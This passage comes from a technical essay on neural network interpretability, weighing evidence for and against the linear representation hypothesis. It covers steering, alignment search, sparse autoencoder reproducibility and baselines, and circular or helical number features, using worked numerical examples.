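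Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each is 11 degrees from it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each is 63 degrees from it, so adding (1, 0) matches neither difference well. Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

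Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but the measurements would be the same if a label such as "wants power" covered several unrelated variables, each with its own direction. The two measures are useful to a pragmatist either way, because they help predict from the training data whether steering will work. Braun also found that seven kinds of training prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. This is harder for a realist to explain, because successful steering doesn't identify one of them as the network's own.

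### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a stricter test that starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes. A researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple algorithm and tries to match its variables to parts of the network. The match is good if changing a part of the network has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

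Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then checks whether both are true.

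Suppose h₁ is the network's version of the variable for p. We can test this with a base input where p = 0 and q = 1, and a source input where both are 1. Replacing the algorithm's base value of p with the source value makes both values true, so the algorithm answers "true". The same replacement in the network sets h₁ to its source value, 0.60, and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false", which doesn't match the algorithm.

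The network keeps p and q separate along directions rotated from its own axes, and rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers (p, q). If we change the first rotated coordinate from 0 to 1, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations automatically:

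1. Choose an algorithm and one of its variables.
2. Choose a starting rotation of a layer's activations, and assign some of the rotated coordinates to the variable.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, copy those coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that they agree more often.
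5. Test the final rotation on new pairs of inputs.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. The number of coordinates also has to be chosen. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes trying several numbers and keeping the best, while the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number along with the rotation. If the search ends with a single coordinate, it has found a direction.

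Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal, and found that it perfectly matched an algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair. They found another perfect match between a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another and an algorithm with a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the part of the model that matched this variable consisted of two separate representations, one for each word. Swapping that part between inputs had worked perfectly, even though it moved representations of the two words rather than a representation of whether one implies the other. In the first network, the variables for equality couldn't be broken down into the individual objects in this way.

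### A route the network does not normally take

Alignment search chooses directions for their effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the search can find a direction that changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x using three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it normally comes entirely from the third. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

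Suppose we patch activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. The activations for inputs of 1 and 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch uses variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second unit, which is normally off. We can't tell the two patches apart from the output alone.

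Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to someone, the model usually names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name came first to the residual stream, that later heads read this information, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found that patching one direction in that MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the component of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent.

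They argue that the same thing may explain why researchers can often change a fact that a model states by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. The edit may work by opening a dormant route.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations commonly vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can have a component that later layers ignore. In the toy network, removing the ignored component from the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so even the unit the network uses counts as an illusion by this test.

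The figure of 1.8 depends on the vector's length, though. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and if we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the suspicious direction then passes as well, because removing its ignored component leaves a vector that points the same way. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer would let the two directions swap roles. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

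Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. But the patch also reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names by 46.7 per cent. This reduction is not trivial, as it could be if the model had hardly any preference to begin with. The model initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and the reduction would lower those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer.

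Despite their dispute, both groups found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that changes the answer in 70 to 75 per cent of cases when patched, and both think it represents which name came first. Other evidence supports this interpretation. Makelov and colleagues computed another direction from the attention scores of the later heads that read this information, without searching for an effect on the output, and patching it changed the answer in 45.1 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues found that the information appears mainly when the attention heads of layer 8 add their output, which matches the earlier work. A realist needs this kind of evidence because it shows where the network writes the information and which parts read it when nobody intervenes.

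### Too much freedom and too little

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations. This restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis and is not required by the definition of causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under fairly weak assumptions. These assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from some activation.

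The reason is much the same as for Pimentel and colleagues' unlimited probe. If every input has its own activation, a complex enough map can work like a lookup table that lists the values of the algorithm's variables for each activation. When the researcher changes a variable, the map only has to return some activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then does the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

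This also happens in practice. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary and John task with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, even though the models couldn't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training has a detectable effect. But there is no agreed way to decide when a map is too complex.

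Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite earlier work in which even linear alignment search had substantial effects in models with random weights. When researchers corrected for this with control tasks, the search was on average less selective than simpler methods, including the difference between average activations. A linear search also misses variables that a network represents nonlinearly. Allowing more complicated maps to capture those variables makes the search more flexible, when it is already too flexible.

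The test is informative only if we restrict the maps, and restricting them to linear ones assumes something about how networks represent information. This is a problem for the realist, because a successful linear search then can't serve as independent proof that the network's own format is linear. The search still provides some evidence. It can fail, as it did in the MLP of GPT-2, and a large gap between a trained network and an untrained one shows that the method alone didn't produce the result. The realist also has a reason to prefer linear maps that doesn't depend on the hypothesis, which is that each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum. A pragmatist has less to explain, and can use linear maps because they are simple and check that they work on new inputs.

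Rozner and Shain propose a way to avoid choosing a map. They train a model briefly on one altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and see which other sentences the change affects. If the model represents the bird and the verb "to duck" separately, the change should spread mostly to sentences about the bird. In a similar test with the ending *-er*, which means different things in "teacher" and "taller", the spread of changes separated the two uses with a score of 0.89 in RoBERTa-large, compared with 0.52 with random weights and 0.5 for chance. Comparing activations directly, at whichever layer worked best, separated the uses at least as well in all five models they tested, but that comparison doesn't test cause and effect. The results suggest that the trained models distinguish the two uses, but they are not evidence that the models store the distinction as a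 direction, because the method doesn't look for directions.

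## Whether there is one correct set of features

Even if a network stores and uses its features as directions, that may not determine which directions they are. The activation (2, 1) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), so one analyst can find a feature along each axis. It also equals 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), so another analyst can find two different features. More activations won't show which analyst is right, because whenever the first reads the values x and y, the second reads (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, and both reconstruct the activation exactly. Switching between these descriptions doesn't change the network's weights, unlike rotating the residual stream.

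Every point in a plane can be written as a weighted sum of any two directions that don't lie on the same line. Any list of vectors can be written as sums of directions, so saying this of activations doesn't identify one correct set. A realist who wants one has to add a further condition, usually sparsity.

### How sparsity is meant to choose

Suppose two features seldom occur together, so that most activations lie on one of the axes, like (2, 0). Describing this activation takes one active entry with the axes and two with the diagonals, since (2, 0) = 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Many sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which is also smaller for the axes. If all directions have length one, the sum is 2 for the axes and 2.83 for the diagonals.

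For (2, 1), however, the sums are 3 for the axes and 2.83 for the diagonals. On texts where most activations were like this, the penalty would be lower for the diagonals, even if the network computed with the axes. The choice of dictionary therefore depends on which features occur together in the texts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses Smith's coloured shapes to show how a sparsity penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose the network has six directions, three for colours and three for shapes, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The correct dictionary then has two active entries for every input, such as "red" and "circle", and a penalty of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, has only one active entry per input and a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct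 every activation perfectly, so an autoencoder with room for nine entries will do better on its training objective by learning the combinations.

The two dictionaries differ in how they handle a combination missing from the training data. If the data contained no blue squares, the autoencoder would learn the other eight combinations and could not reconstruct a blue square from them. It can add entries but not subtract them, and its only entries containing blue would be "blue circle" and "blue triangle". The six-entry dictionary would add "blue" to "square", as the network does.

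Even the six directions aren't fully determined by these data. One can add any vector t to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions without changing any activation, because every input has exactly one colour and one shape. The activations therefore determine the difference between the red and green directions, but not the red direction itself.

### What would make the answer unique

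Something is identifiable if the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one answer, or several answers that differ only in ways we have agreed to ignore. Joshi and colleagues call a group of answers that the evidence can't tell apart an equivalence class. Reordering a dictionary's directions is harmless, and so is doubling a direction's length while halving its coefficient. A realist can therefore hope at most for a dictionary that is unique up to order and scale.

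Activations alone don't provide this. As Joshi and colleagues note, earlier work proved that one can't recover hidden variables from unlabelled observations without assuming some further structure. In October 2026, the three researchers who had distinguished linear representation from linear accessibility published a set of assumptions that would be enough. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume the following:

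- Every activation is exactly a sum of M feature directions multiplied by non-negative values, of which at most K are above zero.
- No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so no activation has two such descriptions.
- For every group of K features, there are inputs in which exactly these features vary freely in strength.

They prove that any exact dictionary that meets the second condition for its own number of active entries is then either the original in a different order or less economical. No such dictionary can use fewer than K active entries, however many entries it has in total. If it has fewer than M entries, some input needs at least 2K active ones. Earlier theorems established uniqueness only among dictionaries with exactly M entries and K active.

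The coloured shapes don't contradict this theorem because they violate the third assumption. No input has two colours, and no input is strongly red but only weakly circular. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, a single "red circle" entry could no longer replace separate "red" and "circle" entries, because it fixes the ratio between the two strengths.

Real language models probably violate the third assumption too. The current word at a given position in a text can't be both "cat" and "dog", so a model that represents the current word has many features that exclude one another. The theorem shows that a unique correct set of directions could exist, but not that any real network has one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one might take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the linear representation hypothesis.

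The second theorem is closer to practice, since it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. It assumes that for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other, that exactly K features are active in each input, and that the autoencoder also allows K active entries. A dictionary with m entries recovers every feature that is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. As m grows, it recovers more features, starting with the most common. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary of 10,000 entries is guaranteed to recover only about 100 features, up to a constant factor, though simulations recovered far more.

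A further problem arises when one concept contains another. Suppose a network represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), and every text about a dog is also about an animal. A text with a value of 1 for each has the activation (1, 1). But "dog" could equally lie along (−1, 1) if the text has an animal value of 2, since 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (1, 1). In both dictionaries, the same texts activate each entry and the same number of entries are active, yet the dog directions are 45 degrees apart. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues prove only that a large enough dictionary recovers *when* each feature is active. This is awkward for a realist about directions, because concepts very often contain other concepts.

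Other kinds of evidence can narrow the choice of features. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under suitable assumptions, the autoencoders recover these concepts up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

### The same data, a different seed

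If the activations and the training objective determined a single dictionary of features, and training reliably found it, two autoencoders trained on the same data should learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tested this with autoencoders that were trained on the same texts in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Most were TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation and set the rest to zero.

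Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the algorithm matched the two entries both by their encoder weights and by their decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their entries, and two of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

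Some of the unmatched entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly well which texts would activate it. Its best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher with just the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the entry was missing.

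Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can get stuck. This explanation is compatible with realism, because training that gets stuck can miss a unique best answer.

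In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared in the other runs, again using a similarity threshold of 0.7. About 52 per cent of the entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable entries.

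The unstable entries also tended to occupy the same part of activation space in every run, which suggests that the runs divided a shared region differently. But this region's effective dimension was still about 60 per cent of the whole space, compared with 80 per cent for the stable entries.

An experiment with artificial data shows that an entry can be unstable across runs even if it corresponds to a real feature. Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 features with directions spread over 32 dimensions, and 20 more whose directions all lay in one plane. All 100 features generated the data in the same way. Autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

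Stability also does not show that an entry is correct. Autoencoders that use the absolute-value penalty are far more stable than TopK ones. In the same layer of GPT-2, only 0.3 per cent of their entries were unstable, but these autoencoders explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at about the same sparsity. Runs with different seeds might also all learn the same nine combinations of colour and shape. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more repeatable dictionary by pooling the entries from several runs, keeping those that recurred most, and training briefly again. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. Its repeatability helps others reproduce results, but it inherits any mistake the runs share.

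### Larger dictionaries

Feature splitting was an early sign that a larger dictionary might not simply be a more complete version of a smaller one. In feature splitting, several narrower entries in a larger dictionary replace a single entry in a small one. For example, an entry for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three. One responded to letters, one to digits, and one to text encoded from ordinary characters.

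Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide into smaller parts). To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An added entry should improve the reconstruction if it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, but make the reconstruction worse if it duplicates information already there, because that information then counts twice.

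Some entries in larger dictionaries had no close match in the smaller one, which was therefore incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the closest entry in the 768-entry dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Other entries in larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller one, as an entry for "blue square" would resemble those for both "blue" and "square".

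To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to represent each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the entries that made up a direction, a language model picked the right original entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time.

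This is decent evidence that many directions share parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are the network's own units. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. It also relied on sparsity, so any reason to doubt the first dictionary applies to the second as well. A network could have a variable for Einstein even if it stored that variable near those for scientists and Germans. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits their task.

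Peng and colleagues think larger dictionaries can succeed. Their second theorem predicts that common features found by a small dictionary should stay in all larger ones. Their separate result for hierarchies predicts that broad features lost through splitting should eventually come back. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the 4,096-entry dictionaries, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every larger dictionary.

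They also found a broad feature that disappeared and then returned as the dictionary grew. The smallest dictionary for Google's embedding model had an entry for words beginning with "a", which responded to nearly all the examples starting with "ab". With 2,048 entries, the most similar entry responded to only 24 per cent of those examples, because separate entries covered combinations such as "ab" and "ap". With 131,072 entries, the dictionary had a general "a" entry as well as the narrower ones, and the general entry responded to 95 per cent of the examples.

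The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest. They suspect that much splitting comes from allowing too few active entries, and that this happened in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to the entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. If they are right, the three directions are similar because each contains a general San Francisco component that should have its own entry.

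These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to. A small dictionary consists mainly of common features, which can appear in both of two runs even when the runs differ in thousands of rare ones. The number of active entries matters in both cases, but nobody knows the right number for a real network. Peng and colleagues also haven't yet tested the residual stream of a language model, which most of the dispute is about.

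### A description of the data

Dictionaries that agree may still describe the texts better than they describe the network. For example, the early layers of a network that draws any animal on request might interpret the request and turn it into fifty numbers, for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The later layers could then use only these numbers, without treating giraffes as a category.

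An autoencoder trained on the later layers could still learn an entry for "giraffe", another for "elephant", and, if its dictionary were large enough, one for "fat giraffe". This dictionary is sparse because each request activates one entry, whereas the network's own fifty attributes are all active every time. Steering would seem to confirm the "giraffe" label, since setting that entry high would give all fifty attributes their giraffe values and make the network draw a giraffe. But a researcher who set the attributes by hand could also get a unicorn, even if none had appeared in training, and could not have learned from the dictionary of animals that this was possible.

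Unlike this network, a language model does many different things, and it does only a few of them on any one text. Fifty attributes for drawing animals would be inactive in most texts, and therefore sparse. A dictionary that also has to cover everything else may not have room for a thousand separate animals, so learning the fifty attributes could be more efficient. But this reply depends on the dictionary being small. If researchers enlarge it without allowing more active entries, listing the animals becomes easier. Whatever the dictionary's size, a limit of 32 active entries, which is common, would rule out describing a giraffe by all fifty attributes.

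One way to separate the effect of the data from that of the network is to remove what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For 100 entries sampled from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated each one. It then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

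In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. Text evidently keeps enough structure, even after passing through untrained layers, for an autoencoder to find entries that people can describe. A high average score for descriptions is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned.

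The entries themselves differed, however. In the random models, entries at every depth mostly responded to one or a few words. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable entries fell sharply.

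So some tests can detect an effect of training, but neither test would reveal the mistake about giraffes. The later layers of the trained drawing network would group their activations by animal, so every seed might produce a "giraffe" entry. A network with random weights would not have computed the fifty attributes. The same doubt applies to Peng and colleagues' finding that dictionaries for two embedding models trained by different companies had about 11,000 matching entries. The two models may have learned the same features, or the two dictionaries may reflect the same patterns in the texts.

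### Planted features and random baselines

Researchers can check a dictionary learned from artificial data against the directions that generated the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

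When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three autoencoders accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. It differs from TopK only in fixing the number of active entries across a batch of activations instead of for each activation.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types now accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

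Such failures do not show that there is no correct set of features. Korznikov and colleagues had planted a correct set in this experiment, and TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find it when all features were equally common. The results also limit how far Peng and colleagues' second theorem applies in practice, because it covers only dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The planted directions would have given almost perfect reconstructions, and those from three of the four autoencoders were far worse.

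For real networks, researchers must rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well autoencoders score when they can hardly learn. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept its random decoder directions fixed throughout training, and another kept its random encoder weights fixed. The third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

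The table gives results for BatchTopK. Probing measures how well the single best entry predicts a property such as the sentiment of a text. Editing measures whether swapping entries can change one fact without disturbing others, for example changing the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while the language it gives stays French.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
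| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained autoencoders, based on comparing the trained autoencoders with the best baseline on each measure. No single baseline does well on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

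The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. The similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. An entry that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version's good scores may partly reflect what it learned within that limit.

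The results from the fully frozen versions are harder to dismiss. With 73,728 random directions, the best single entry predicted properties of a text almost as well as the best entry in a trained dictionary, probably because a collection that large has some entries that match any given property. So good probing scores are weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's features.

Korznikov and colleagues propose these baselines as a minimum standard for new methods. A dictionary that clearly beat all of them would have learned something from the activations, but it might still be the wrong dictionary. For example, a dictionary of the nine combinations of colour and shape would easily beat a random one, even though the network has only six directions.

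## Whether the claims can be shown false

The strong linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent every feature as a direction. It is the easiest of the claims to test, because one feature that a network uses but represents in some other way would refute it.

### Weekdays in a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Joshua Engels and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions and don't break down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude together need two dimensions, but they vary more or less independently, so they count as two features. A set of dog breeds also breaks down, because no dog has two breeds and each breed can have its own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of its space splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

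To find candidates, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions and rebuilt GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. Of 1,000 groups, those for days of the week, years of the twentieth century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. In each of these groups, the days, years or months lay in order around a circle.

No single direction captures such a circle. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the direction from the centre to Monday (0.62 on a circle of radius one). Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also have the weekday circle, and it affects their answers to problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved an early layer's activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. This changed the output almost as much as replacing the whole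 activation.

A defender of directions can reply that the days are seven features sharing a plane, like the five features that formed a pentagon in the toy networks. A neuron that projects onto Monday's direction and subtracts 0.7 gets 0.3 for Monday, −0.08 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so it responds only to Monday. On this view, the points between the days have no meaning, whereas a continuous circular feature should have values there.

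Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for such values, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's later activations and output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long step out of the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", also mostly put the activation near one of the two days' directions. Sentences that gave the two days equal odds moved it 21 to 27 per cent closer to the circle's centre.

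Seven directions with varying strengths would behave like this. The directions wouldn't need to be in calendar order, but Gupta and colleagues cite work in which correlations in the training data produce such arrangements. They also warn that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a network normally uses. Weekdays are already discrete, so they are a favourable case for the defender.

### Numbers on a helix

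Numbers are harder to explain away. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C × (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …)

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine quantities in activation space. The first grows steadily with the number, while each pair goes round a circle once every T steps, so the shape is a kind of helix. The numbers 13 and 23 occupy the same place on the circle of period 10, which records the last digit.

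To test the fit, they replaced a number's activation in GPT-J, during an addition problem, with the helix's approximation of a different number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 6.13 for an approximation built from the activations' nine main axes of variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, and the original helix still placed numbers left out of the fit sensibly. The helix did worse than the nine axes on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not fully capture how the model represents numbers.

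A model can also contain a shape without using it in the way one would expect. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model arranges the months in a circle, but it finds the answer by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. When Feucht and colleagues moved the intermediate result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The addition itself uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so this result doesn't restore the strong hypothesis.

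Yet the formula for the helix is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, the columns of C. If quantities such as the cosine of 36n degrees count as features of a number n, then the helix consists of linear features. This is natural for period 2, because the sine is always zero and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, which leaves an ordinary direction for evenness. For the other periods, we can keep the strong hypothesis only if we accept as features whatever quantities make the formula linear.

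### Position stored as size

The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The largest networks gave each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest used the same directions for every position and distinguished positions by vector magnitude.

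Suppose symbol A lies along (1, 0) and symbol B along (0, 1), and the network stores the second symbol at a tenth the size of the first. The sequence AB is then (1, 0.1), BA is (0.1, 1) and AA is (1.1, 0). The network outputs the larger symbol, subtracts it, and reads the second symbol from what is left. No linear probe can tell whether the second symbol is A. It would have to score both AA and BA above AB, but scoring AA above AB requires more weight on the first coordinate than on the second, and scoring BA above AB requires the opposite.

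Csordás and colleagues tested three accounts of the code by using each to change symbols in the stored sequence. The table shows the percentage of altered sequences that the network then repeated correctly.

| Units in the network | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbours | Size marks position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
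| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The values in the last column are high even for networks with separate subspaces, so a successful intervention does not necessarily show which code a network uses. The failures in the first two columns are more informative.

Whether this refutes the strong hypothesis depends on the definition of linear storage. By Garg and colleagues' definition, even the size code is linear, because "A in first place" always adds (1, 0) and "A in second place" always adds (0.1, 0). But the two features share a direction, and making the second vector ten times longer turns it into the first. That contradicts Olah's idea that scaling a vector makes its feature stronger. A realist who gives each feature its own direction must abandon the strong hypothesis for these networks. The code may not matter much for language models, since it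 appears only in small networks and suits only sequences that the network reads back in a fixed order.

### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different unit. In a network whose neurons replace negative results with zero, each activation leaves some later neurons on and others off. Activations that produce the same pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Within each polytope, the rest of the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

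A direction can mean different things in different regions of activation space. The earlier neuron reads along (1, 0) and subtracts 0.6, so it does not respond to a second feature stored along (0.6, 0.8) when that feature has a value of 1. If the value is 2, the neuron computes 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 and responds as though the first feature were present. Black and colleagues saw a similar change in an image classifier, which classified a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up one layer's activations.

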